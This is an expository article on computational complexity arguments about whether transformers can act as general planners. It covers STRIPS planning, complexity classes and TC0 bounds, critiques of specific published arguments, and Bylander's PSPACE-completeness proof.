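# Computational complexity arguments against transformers as general planners

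## Planning problems, complexity classes and how a transformer computes

Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known initial state to a goal, when every action has one known effect. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, performs only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Some researchers therefore conclude that no transformer can be a general planner, meaning a single system that correctly answers every classical planning problem, whatever its size.

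### A planning problem in STRIPS

Researchers usually write planning problems in STRIPS, a notation named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, the 1971 program that planned the movements of the robot Shakey. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes the simplified version now in use, in which a problem has four parts: a set of facts, each true or false; a set of actions; the facts that are true at the start; and the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can be taken), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. All other facts stay the same.

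Blocksworld is the standard toy example. Take three blocks, A, B and C, on a table with room for all of them. Only a block with nothing on top can move, and blocks move one at a time. Twelve facts are enough to describe any arrangement: six of the form "A is on B", three of the form "A is on the table" and three of the form "A is clear", meaning that nothing sits on it. At the start C is on A, while A and B are on the table, so that B and C are clear and A is not. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One of the available actions is this:

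The action "move C from A to the table" has two preconditions, that C is on A and that C is clear. It adds the facts that C is on the table and that A is clear, and it deletes the fact that C is on A.

After this action, all three blocks are clear and on the table. Moving B onto C and then A onto B completes the tower, so these three actions in this order form a valid plan. No shorter plan exists, because each block has to move at least once. The order matters because moving B onto C first would achieve half of the goal but bury A under two blocks, which the planner would then have to remove. That first move is possible because B and C are both clear at the start.

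Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, but ten blocks, which take 110 facts to describe, can be arranged in about 59 million. This growth is the basic difficulty of planning. Helmert and Röger (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, point out that ordinary graph search solves any planning problem in time polynomial in the number of states, but the planner receives facts as input, and the number of states is exponential in the number of facts.

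The number of actions grows as well, and even the three-block example has eighteen. It is easier to write one action with variables, "move block x from y to z", than to list them all. The variables can stand for any blocks. A problem in this form is called a lifted planning problem, and a short text can stand for a great many concrete actions. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the single action "load" has 45 million concrete instances. Complexity theory measures the time or memory a problem requires relative to the length of the input, so results for lifted problems differ from results for problems that list every action.

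### Four tasks that share the name "planning"

The debate about transformers often conflates four tasks. Plan existence is the yes/no question of whether a problem has any solution. Satisficing planning means producing a valid plan of any length. Optimal planning means producing a plan with the fewest actions or the lowest total action cost. Plan checking means determining whether, in a given plan, every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

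In Blocksworld, these problems differ greatly in difficulty. Deciding whether a plan exists is trivial, because any arrangement of blocks can be turned into any other. Finding some plan is nearly as easy, because a system can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. But Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, cites two proofs that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most theorists believe that none exists. So stacking blocks correctly shows little about a system's ability to plan in general, and a system that misses the shortest plan has failed at the NP-hard version of the task.

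For STRIPS problems in general, finding any plan and finding a shortest one fall in the same complexity class when posed as yes/no questions. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists, which is the yes/no form of optimal planning.

Checking a plan is the easy task, but it can still take a long time. A checker goes through the plan once, so its work grows with the plan's length, which can be exponential in the size of the problem description. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. With twenty discs, that is 1,048,575 moves, although the puzzle's STRIPS description still fits on a few pages in lifted form.

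### Worst cases, reductions and completeness

A "problem" in complexity theory is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and each question is an instance. Complexity is a property of the family, and describes how the time or memory that a method needs grows as the input gets longer. A single instance, such as the three-block puzzle above, has no complexity of its own, because a program could store the three moves and print them. The usual measure is the worst case, which is the time or memory needed for the most demanding instance of each input length. Aiello and Georgievski warn that a worst-case result may reveal very little about the average instance, or about the instances that come up in a particular application.

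Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using a reduction, a quick translation that turns any instance of one into an instance of the other with the same answer. Helmert and Röger give a short reduction from plan existence to the question of whether a plan exists within a given length bound. If a plan visits the same state twice, removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that still works. Since n facts allow at most 2ⁿ states, any solvable problem has a plan of at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. For the three-block example, with its twelve facts, the bound is 4,095. A plan therefore exists exactly when one exists within this bound, and the translation is quick because 2ⁿ − 1 takes only n binary digits to write down. A fast method for the bounded question would also give a fast method for plan existence, so if plan existence is hard, the bounded question is at least as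 hard.

A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the everyday example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No one knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. The same holds for colouring maps with three colours, finding the shortest tour through a list of cities and tens of thousands of other problems. These problems all reduce to each other, so a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

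The translation must use few computational resources relative to the classes being compared, or it could do the hard part of the computation itself. A polynomial-time translation meets this condition for classes above polynomial time. For the much smaller classes that describe a transformer's forward pass, theorists require a translation that runs in logarithmic memory.

### Five classes and their order

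P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. For example, finding 300 people in a network who are all friends with one another may be infeasible, but checking a proposed list is quick. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This allows far more steps than a polynomial time limit does, because a program can overwrite and reuse memory. A machine with only n bits can pass through 2ⁿ configurations before it has to repeat one.

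L is a far smaller class. A program in L may reread its input as often as necessary, but its working memory grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for a handful of counters and pointers. On an input of a million symbols, each pointer takes about twenty bits.

TC0 comes from a different model, the circuit, in which signals flow from the input bits through gates to an output. TC0 circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1), and a gate may take any number of inputs. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. In a TC0 family, the size may grow polynomially with the input length,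 but the depth must stay constant. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate the whole family. Without this condition, the circuits could have answers built in that no program could compute. TC0 circuits are wide and shallow, and they are good at work that splits into independent parts, such as counting, adding and multiplying.

The five classes form a chain:

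TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. These inclusions hold for the following reasons. A program with logarithmic memory can evaluate a constant-depth circuit gate by gate, keeping one pointer for each level. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so it either halts in polynomial time or loops forever. If a program can solve a problem quickly, it can also check solutions to that problem quickly. And a program with polynomial memory can try all the candidate solutions to an NP problem one at a time, erasing each before starting the next.

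Proving that the classes differ is much harder. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that L is different from PSPACE. The proof is a diagonal argument. A program with polynomial memory can take the text of any logarithmic-memory program, simulate that program on its own text, and give the opposite answer. The problem this procedure solves is in PSPACE, but every logarithmic-memory program gets at least one instance of it wrong. Since TC0 lies inside L, TC0 differs from PSPACE too. At least one of the three steps from L up to PSPACE must also be between two different classes, though no one has proved which.

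The other separations are conjectures. Almost all theorists believe that P differs from NP, and hence from PSPACE, but no one has proved either separation. At the lower end of the chain, the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If they were equal, every polynomial-time computation could run at constant depth.

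AI systems settled several famous related questions in the autumn of 2026, but the results are easy to overinterpret. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why this does not separate the ordinary classes. Circuits limited to algebra may be much weaker than circuits that handle individual bits, so a proof that the algebraic circuits fail at some task does not show that the others fail too. For unrestricted circuits, the proven lower bounds on size are still very small. P ≠ NP would follow from a proof that deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable takes circuits larger than any polynomial. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) reports that even for E^NP, a class that contains NP and far more, no one knows whether any problem requires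 n log n gates.

The exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, turned out to be false. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time at least 2 to the power cn for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October OpenAI published a faster algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time still exceeds every polynomial, so P ≠ NP could still be true, but many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis lost their support. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he does not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime, by people or machines. A week earlier Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

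A system shown to be within TC0 or L provably cannot solve PSPACE-complete problems, but for a system shown only to be within P, the same conclusion depends on the very well supported conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE.

### How a transformer produces a token

The transformers in this debate are mostly decoders, the type used in GPT, Claude and Gemini. The following account is simplified; Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the computation in full. The network takes a sequence of n tokens, converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position), and passes the n vectors through a stack of layers.

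Each layer has two stages. In the first, attention, every position collects information from itself and from the positions before it, never from later ones. The network computes a score for each such pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

yᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from position j, and αᵢⱼ is its weight in the average for position i. Real models compute several such averages in parallel in every layer. In the second stage, a small network transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

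After this forward pass, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again on n + 1 tokens. Chain of thought consists of the tokens the model generates this way before its answer. Each becomes input to later passes, so chain of thought adds sequential steps that a single pass lacks.

The total number of operations in a transformer's pass grows with the length of the input, but its sequential depth, the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, is fixed. The claim that a transformer does "a fixed amount of computation per token" confuses these two quantities. With n tokens, one attention average involves n(n + 1)/2 pairs of positions in each layer, which is 500,500 pairs for a thousand tokens and about 50 million for ten thousand. All those pairs can be computed at the same time, but each layer needs the vectors from the layer below, and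 the number of layers is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand. Making the network wider does not increase its sequential depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) offers the intuition that extra width and precision give a constant-depth transformer more space for intermediate values but no fundamentally more powerful computation.

Whether the number of steps is fixed depends on what counts as one step. Here, averaging n numbers takes a constant number of steps, as it does in TC0, whose gates take any number of inputs. On hardware that adds numbers in pairs, the number of steps would grow with the logarithm of n. The theorems that place a forward pass inside TC0 count steps the first way. They also assume log precision, meaning that numbers inside the network have a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

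A task that people do step by step does not always need much depth. One way to check a plan is to simulate it, updating the state after every action, so a thousand actions take a thousand sequential steps. But whether a fact holds just before an action depends only on the most recent earlier action that added or deleted it, or on the initial state if there is none. In the three-block plan, the last move requires A to be clear. The only earlier action that affected this fact is the first move, which added it, so the precondition holds. A circuit can check all preconditions of all actions this way simultaneously, at a depth that does not grow with the plan. Circuits of this kind cannot decide plan existence in general, because that would place a PSPACE-complete problem inside TC0, and therefore inside L.

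Some transformers are designed without a fixed depth. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a depth-recurrent model, which passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly and can use more rounds for harder inputs. The constant-depth limit does not apply when the number of rounds grows with the input.

### What an architecture can express and what training finds

A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Statements about what transformers "can" compute usually concern expressivity, which is what some setting of the weights could compute, whether or not training ever finds that setting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes expressivity as a property of the set of functions the architecture can represent, independent of training, and adds that practical transformers operate far inside this limit.

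A proof that no setting of the weights solves a problem therefore rules out every model that fits the theorem's assumptions, regardless of data or training. A proof that a suitable setting exists establishes much less. Usually someone has constructed the weights by hand, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, may never find them.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) gives an example of how wide the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn. With hand-set weights and unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues limits length generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. In their model of learning, which assumes a finite set of tokens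 and standard position encodings, a transformer with chain of thought can achieve length generalization only on problems in TC0.

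## The argument that transformers cannot plan, and who has made it

The argument against transformers as planners is a claim about expressivity, so if it is sound, no amount of training can help. In outline it runs:

1. A general planner answers every classical planning problem correctly, whatever its size.
2. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so the computation it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.
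3. A transformer does only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces.
4. A system with so little computation cannot solve a PSPACE-complete problem.
5. Therefore no transformer is a general planner.

Premise 1 is a definition. Bylander proved the first half of premise 2, and the second half depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, where "limited" can refer to the total number of operations or the number that must happen one after another. The published versions mostly count total operations, which is the weaker choice.

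### What "in general", "a transformer" and "plan" can mean

For a complexity theorist, solving a problem in general means getting every instance right at every size, while an engineer may only want a system that handles many kinds of problem at practical sizes. In planning, these two standards differ greatly. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites Bylander's result but notes that many planning programs work well across a wide range of domains. Bylander attributed their success to analysis and algorithms specific to each domain.

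According to *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014), STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete because it allows exponentially long plans. If plans are limited to some fixed polynomial length, the problem is in NP. Someone who would never carry out a billion-step plan needs to solve only this version, which is still hard but easier than the problem in premise 2. If the problems themselves have a maximum size, there are finitely many of them, so an enormous network could in principle store all the answers. The argument therefore applies only to a single fixed network that faces problems of unlimited size.

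"A transformer" may mean a single forward pass that produces one token, a model that first writes thousands of tokens of chain of thought, or an agent, which is a program that runs a model repeatedly and lets it execute code or call other software. Premise 3 is true of the model in all three cases, but it limits the whole computation only when there is a single pass.

"Plan" can refer to any of the four tasks from plan checking to optimal planning, and in everyday use to something looser. *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowing about a domain (which actions exist, what they require, which recipes usually work) from being able to combine that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. Writing a wedding outline that nobody intends to execute as it stands requires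 only the knowledge, but readers easily mistake such an outline for an executable plan.

### Constant time per token

The simplest form of the argument starts from the observation that a model does no more computation for a difficult token than for an easy one. For example, it performs the same number of operations to name the capital of France as to say whether a planning problem with a few hundred facts has a solution, provided the first prompt is padded to the length of the second and both call for a one-word answer. If the model always answered such planning questions correctly, the argument goes, it would be solving a hard problem in constant time, which is impossible.

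This conclusion is hasty because the work a transformer does per token grows with the input and with the size of the network. For any given problem size, someone could build a larger network that does more work per token, so the limit differs between networks.

Before answering, the model can also write 10,000 tokens, each with its own forward pass, and the architecture does not fix that number.

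In one sentence of their introduction, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue that a system that takes constant time to produce the next token "cannot possibly be doing ...". A footnote gives the example of asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not". This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a program can search through all possible proofs and eventually find one if the theorem follows, but no program can also stop with a correct "no" in every case where it does not. A model that simply outputs "yes" or "no" would take no longer to answer this than any other yes/no question.

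One reply is that every computer does a bounded amount of work per step. A processor can still run a planning program for a week because the number of clock cycles has no fixed limit. Constant time per token therefore matters only if the number of tokens is also limited.

Another difficulty is that no program decides first-order entailment, so any machine that always answers yes or no, including every theorem prover with a time limit, will get some of these questions wrong. Such errors therefore cannot show that transformers are worse than other machines. *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, a company that runs conferences for web developers, makes a similar reply to a different impossibility result. That result defines hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function, a definition under which a pocket calculator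 also hallucinates.

Plan existence would have been a better example, because it is decidable. A classical planner that always answers correctly may take far longer on some problems than on others of the same length, whereas a single forward pass takes the same time on each. With that example, the footnote would be a reasonable argument against planning in a single forward pass.

In the footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a model can write out its reasoning. They respond that anyone who brings in chain-of-thought prompts or step-by-step training data is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training". This had some force in 2024, when chain of thought often relied on worked examples in the prompt, so some of the reasoning came from the person who wrote them. Later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 write long chains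 of thought in response to an unchanged question. Their training is different, but that does not limit how many steps they take when they answer. A model that writes more tokens for harder questions does take longer to answer them, which meets the condition set in the footnote.

The same paper's remedy also adds steps. In the LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan and external programs check it. For planning problems, the main checker can be VAL, a standard plan validator. If the plan fails, the checkers return anything from a bare "try again" to a full list of errors, and the model proposes another. Any plan that passes is correct according to the checker's description of the domain, but the loop finds one only if the model eventually proposes it.

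Shaastra, the science magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes the method as an early case of inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computation on harder problems. Each token in a proposal takes bounded time, so the framework relies on many bounded steps adding up to a long computation. The external checker adds a guarantee of correctness, which is separate from computing time.

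The constant-time sentence is a small part of the paper, which relies mainly on experiments. Kambhampati and colleagues think that language models mostly retrieve approximate versions of plans they have seen. If so, they add, a task's computational complexity should not affect how well a model does on it. This objection is different from the complexity argument and hard to reconcile with it, since the complexity argument assumes that a task's complexity limits what a model can do.

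### The operation count of Sikka and Sikka

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, July 2025) presents a more mathematical version of the argument. It argues that language models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that others have carried them out correctly. Its reasoning centers on the amount of computation that attention requires.

Attention over N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, takes on the order of N²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka drop a second term in the full count, N·d², because N can now reach a million and tends to be larger than d. They conclude that a model performs about N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, whatever task the input describes.

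When they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with d = 3072, on inputs of 17 tokens, they counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time, about 123,000 times the 887,808 that N²·d gives. At this length, most of the operations come from applying the model's parameters to each token, not from comparing tokens. The model has about 3.2 billion parameters, and each is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 109 billion operations for 17 tokens. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors, so the discrepancy refutes the claim that N²·d approximates the number of operations, but not a claim about growth.

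The paper then gives tasks that supposedly exceed this amount. Listing all strings of k tokens from a set of n takes about nᵏ steps, and multiplying two n×n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. According to the paper, proving that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest requires comparing it with every other route. Theorem 1 generalises from these cases, claiming that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n < N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

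Sikka and Sikka use "hallucinate" in an unusual sense that includes correct answers the model reached by accident, without carrying out the task properly.

The proof is a short appeal to the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem states that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes/no problems can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller one. Sikka and Sikka infer that no language model can perform tasks requiring more than N²·d time, including the tasks they give as examples.

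### Where the proof fails

The theorem measures the task by the matrix dimension n and the model's computation by the number of tokens N. Two n×n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 2n² tokens. By the paper's count, a pass over that prompt performs at least (2n²)²·d = 4n⁴·d operations, which is always more than n³.

For n = 10, the matrices fill 200 tokens. With d = 3072, the count is 200² × 3072 = 122,880,000 operations, and the schoolbook method needs 1,000 multiplications. That leaves 122,880 operations for each multiplication, and the surplus grows with n. For a prompt of N tokens, schoolbook multiplication takes about (N/2)^1.5 steps, which is fewer than N². The same applies to the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for shortest paths, another of the paper's examples. Its running time is cubic in the number of places on a map, but its input is usually a table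 with an entry for every pair of places.

None of this shows that a given model multiplies matrices correctly. It shows that the operation count gives no reason to expect failure.

Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that the model performs a new calculation for every token, yet they compare the task with only one of those calculations rather than with all the calculations in a response. In yonkeltron's discussion thread *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares this to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a constant amount of work per clock cycle.

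The example about strings shows the same error. Listing every string of ten symbols over a two-symbol alphabet means writing 1,024 strings, each of which follows from the previous one by a simple rule. The output is long for any machine, but no part of it is hard to compute. The paper adds that a model cannot even state how many such strings there are, but that number is nᵏ, here 2¹⁰, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

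The examples also treat the running time of a familiar algorithm as the minimum for the problem. Strassen showed in 1969 that matrix multiplication takes only about n^2.81 operations, and later methods have lowered the exponent further. For the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka put the number of routes to compare at about 10¹⁷. The number is closer to 6 × 10¹⁶, but an algorithm from 1962 avoids comparing them all by storing the best way to visit each subset of cities, and needs about 420 million steps. Sikka and Sikka do specify a check without bounds, heuristics or approximations, but their figure then applies only to one method, and the problem itself may be far easier.

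According to the paper, verifying a solution to a problem that takes n³ time will in general also take at least n³ time. hwayne objects that this confuses solving with verifying, and points to the NP-complete problems. Matrix multiplication is itself a counterexample. To test whether C is the product of A and B, one can multiply a random vector r of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times r. This takes about 3n² multiplications and detects a wrong product at least half the time, so after twenty rounds the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

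Sikka and Sikka's argument is stronger when the task is to verify that a solution is the best possible. Checking that a plan works only requires going through its steps once, while checking that no shorter plan exists can be as hard as planning itself. Their travelling-salesman example is about finding the best solution, so their general claim about verification does not follow from it.

Finally, the hierarchy theorem proves that hard problems exist, but it does not show that the problems in the paper are among them. Its proof constructs a special problem by diagonalisation, the method that separates L from PSPACE. A separate proof would be needed to show that matrix multiplication and route planning require more than a given amount of time, and such proofs are very rare for natural problems.

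The theorem also concerns infinite families of instances, whereas Theorem 1 is about a single prompt. A system that cannot solve a family must fail on some instances but may succeed on most. Read literally, Theorem 1 covers a request to multiply 2 by 3, which is matrix multiplication with n = 1.

A narrower claim is correct. The computation in one pass grows at most polynomially with the length of the prompt, so the time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems solvable in polynomial time are too hard for any fixed transformer to solve in a single pass. The theorem doesn't identify which practical tasks are among these problems.

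### Their case against reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons why models such as o3 and R1 do not escape the limit, and present both as intuitions that they will analyse later. One is that a reasoning model still performs the same bounded operation at each step, while the computation needed at that step may be larger. But an algorithm can divide its work into very small steps. A Turing machine can run any algorithm by reading and writing one symbol at a time.

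The other reason is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. For example, a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens cannot write out the 1,048,575 moves needed to solve a twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi. But this limit comes from the token budget, and a person with a limited supply of paper would face the same problem.

As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of puzzles such as this one. According to the abstract, which Willison quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the models' reasoning effort rose with difficulty and then fell "despite having an adequate token budget". If the models stopped with tokens to spare, a shortage of tokens does not explain the decline. The cause is more likely something about what they had learned, and the complexity argument has no bearing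 on that.

The paper also contradicts itself. It applies Theorem 1 to agents as well as models, but concedes in its discussion that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". When one model reads another's output, a second forward pass starts from the result of the first. The same thing happens when a single model reads back its own tokens. If cooperation between models can overcome the limit, it is hard to see why chain of thought could not.

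### The reception in 2026

The paper attracted little attention until January 2026, when *Wired* published a feature about it. Landymore summarised the coverage for the site Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, had told *Wired* that there was no way agents could be reliable. In the same interview he said that a "pure LLM" has an inherent limitation but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". An agent is a language model with components around it, so Sikka was withdrawing the half of Theorem 1 that concerns agents, which is also the claim in Futurism's headline.

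The Web Directions essay mainly objects that the theorem covers only the forward pass, whereas real agents use scratchpads, run code and call solvers. It still accepts the proof, which contains errors. It also misquotes the theorem, replacing O(n³) with O(N³) and n < N with d < N. This happens to fix one of the errors, because a task that requires N³ operations does exceed N²·d when N is larger than d. The misquoted version would be a sensible statement about one pass, but it would still not apply to matrix multiplication or to a response of many tokens.

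### The argument from sequential depth

Even a flawless operation count would leave a gap in the case of planning, because a polynomial limit on operations excludes general planning only if P ≠ PSPACE. Counting sequential steps gives a result that does not need this conjecture. Premises 3 and 4 then become:

A transformer's forward pass takes the same number of sequential steps however long the input is, so with log precision it can solve only problems in TC0.

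4′. TC0 lies inside L, and L is different from PSPACE.

It follows that no transformer that meets these assumptions can decide plan existence for every STRIPS problem in a single pass. The surplus of operations that defeated Theorem 1 does not help here. Adding a thousand numbers takes about as much work as following a chain of a thousand references, in which each entry of a list gives the position of the next one to read. A circuit of constant depth can do all the additions together, but following the references seems to require successive steps, since each position depends on the entry before it. One shortcut is to work out where two jumps lead from every entry, then four, then eight, but this still takes about ten rounds for a thousand references and more for longer chains. No one knows how to follow such chains at constant depth.

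This version of the argument applies only to transformers that answer in a single pass. With chain of thought, the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the output. If that length is polynomial in the size of the problem, the total computation is polynomial too, and the argument against a general planner again depends on P ≠ PSPACE.

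## Proofs about planning: how hard the general problem is

Every version of the argument relies on Bylander's 1994 theorem that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The proof first gives a procedure that decides this in polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. It then shows how to translate any problem in PSPACE into a STRIPS problem, so planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

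### Deciding in polynomial memory

In a problem with n facts, a state is a list of n yes/no values, which fits in n bits. A program can search for a plan by starting in the initial state and repeatedly guessing an action. If the action's preconditions do not hold, the program fails. Otherwise, it applies the action, overwrites the old state with the new one and adds one to a counter. It answers yes as soon as the goal holds, and gives up when the counter reaches 2ⁿ − 1, because every solvable problem has a plan of at most that length. The counter also fits in n bits, and the program never stores the plan, so it needs little memory even if the plan has billions of steps.

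Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, prove this half of the theorem with nearly the same procedure, except that theirs counts down from a cost limit. In complexity theory, a guessing program decides a problem if some series of guesses leads it to answer yes exactly when the right answer is yes. Real computers cannot guess correctly, but by Savitch's theorem (1970), an ordinary program can decide any problem that a guessing program can decide in polynomial memory, using roughly the square of that memory.

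Bylander describes how this works for planning. To find out whether state S leads to state T within N actions, the program tries every possible halfway state M. For each M, it checks whether S leads to M within N/2 actions and M leads to T within N/2 actions. It splits these checks in the same way until it only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to another. If several states satisfy the goal, it tries each of them as T.

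The program works on one question at a time and then reuses the memory. 2ⁿ reaches 1 after n halvings, so about n questions are open at once, and each needs space for three states and a number. The total is roughly 4n² bits, or about six kilobytes for ten blocks, which are described by n = 110 facts.

The procedure is far too slow to use in practice. For the three-block puzzle with its 12 facts, it could make up to 2¹⁵⁶ (about 10⁴⁷) single-action checks, although the blocks have only 13 arrangements and an ordinary search finishes immediately. The procedure is useful only as a proof that memory is not the obstacle.

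### Turning a Turing machine into a planning problem

The other half starts with a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules determines, for each state and each symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next. The machine accepts its input by entering an accepting state. Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that decides it using only polynomially many cells.

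Helmert and Röger's translation describes such a machine with three kinds of facts: "the machine is in state q", "the head is on cell i" and "cell i contains symbol a". In the initial state of the planning problem, the machine is in its starting state with its head on the first cell, and the tape contains the input followed by blanks. The goal is the single fact that the machine is in its accepting state.

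There is one action for each combination of a rule and a cell. Suppose a rule applies when the machine is in state q and reads a 1, and tells it to write a 0, move right and enter state r. The corresponding action for cell 5 has three preconditions: the machine is in state q, the head is on cell 5, and cell 5 contains 1. The action deletes these three facts and adds three others, namely that the machine is in state r, that the head is on cell 6 and that cell 5 contains 0. (If a rule leaves something unchanged, that fact appears in neither list.)

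The machine is always in exactly one state, with its head on one cell and one symbol in each cell. At most one action can therefore have its preconditions met, and that action is the machine's next step. Any plan must follow the machine step by step, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

The translation is also short. A machine with 10 states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells becomes a problem with 4,010 facts and at most 30,000 actions. A program can write them all out by looping through the rules and cells with a few counters, so the translation needs only logarithmic memory, as the comparison with TC0 and L requires.

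Helmert and Röger point out a further consequence: no polynomial-time translation turns planning into an NP problem, such as satisfiability, unless NP = PSPACE.

In these planning problems, only one action is possible at each step, and the hard part is finding out whether an extremely long forced sequence ever reaches the goal. People tend to think planning is hard because many actions are possible at each step and most lead nowhere, but these problems are hard even without that choice.

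### Long plans and hard decisions

A binary counter shows how long plans can get. It has n bits, all 0 at the start, and the goal is to make them all 1. Each bit has two facts, "bit i is 0" and "bit i is 1", and one action. The action is allowed only when the bit is 0 and all lower bits are 1. It sets the bit to 1 and resets all lower bits to 0, which adds one to the binary number. With three bits, the counter runs through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven actions.

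In every state before the goal, the only possible action is the one for the lowest bit that is still 0. The problem therefore has exactly one plan, which is 2ⁿ − 1 actions long.

| Bits | Facts | Available actions | Length of the only plan | Time at one action per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |

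The shortest plans for the Tower of Hanoi have the same lengths. To move n discs, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the others back on top of it, so each additional disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. Unlike the counter, Hanoi always allows two or three legal moves, so longer plans also exist.

Deciding whether a plan exists can be easy even when the plan is long. The counter clearly has a plan, and looking at the bits is enough to find the next action. The Tower of Hanoi is nearly as simple. The player moves the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) notes that the length of the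 shortest Hanoi plan is quick to compute, but writing out the plan takes exponential time. Any planner that has to list its actions needs that much time, and this limit does not depend on any conjecture about complexity classes.

Long plans are nevertheless necessary for PSPACE-completeness, unless NP = PSPACE, because a family of problems with polynomially long plans is in NP.

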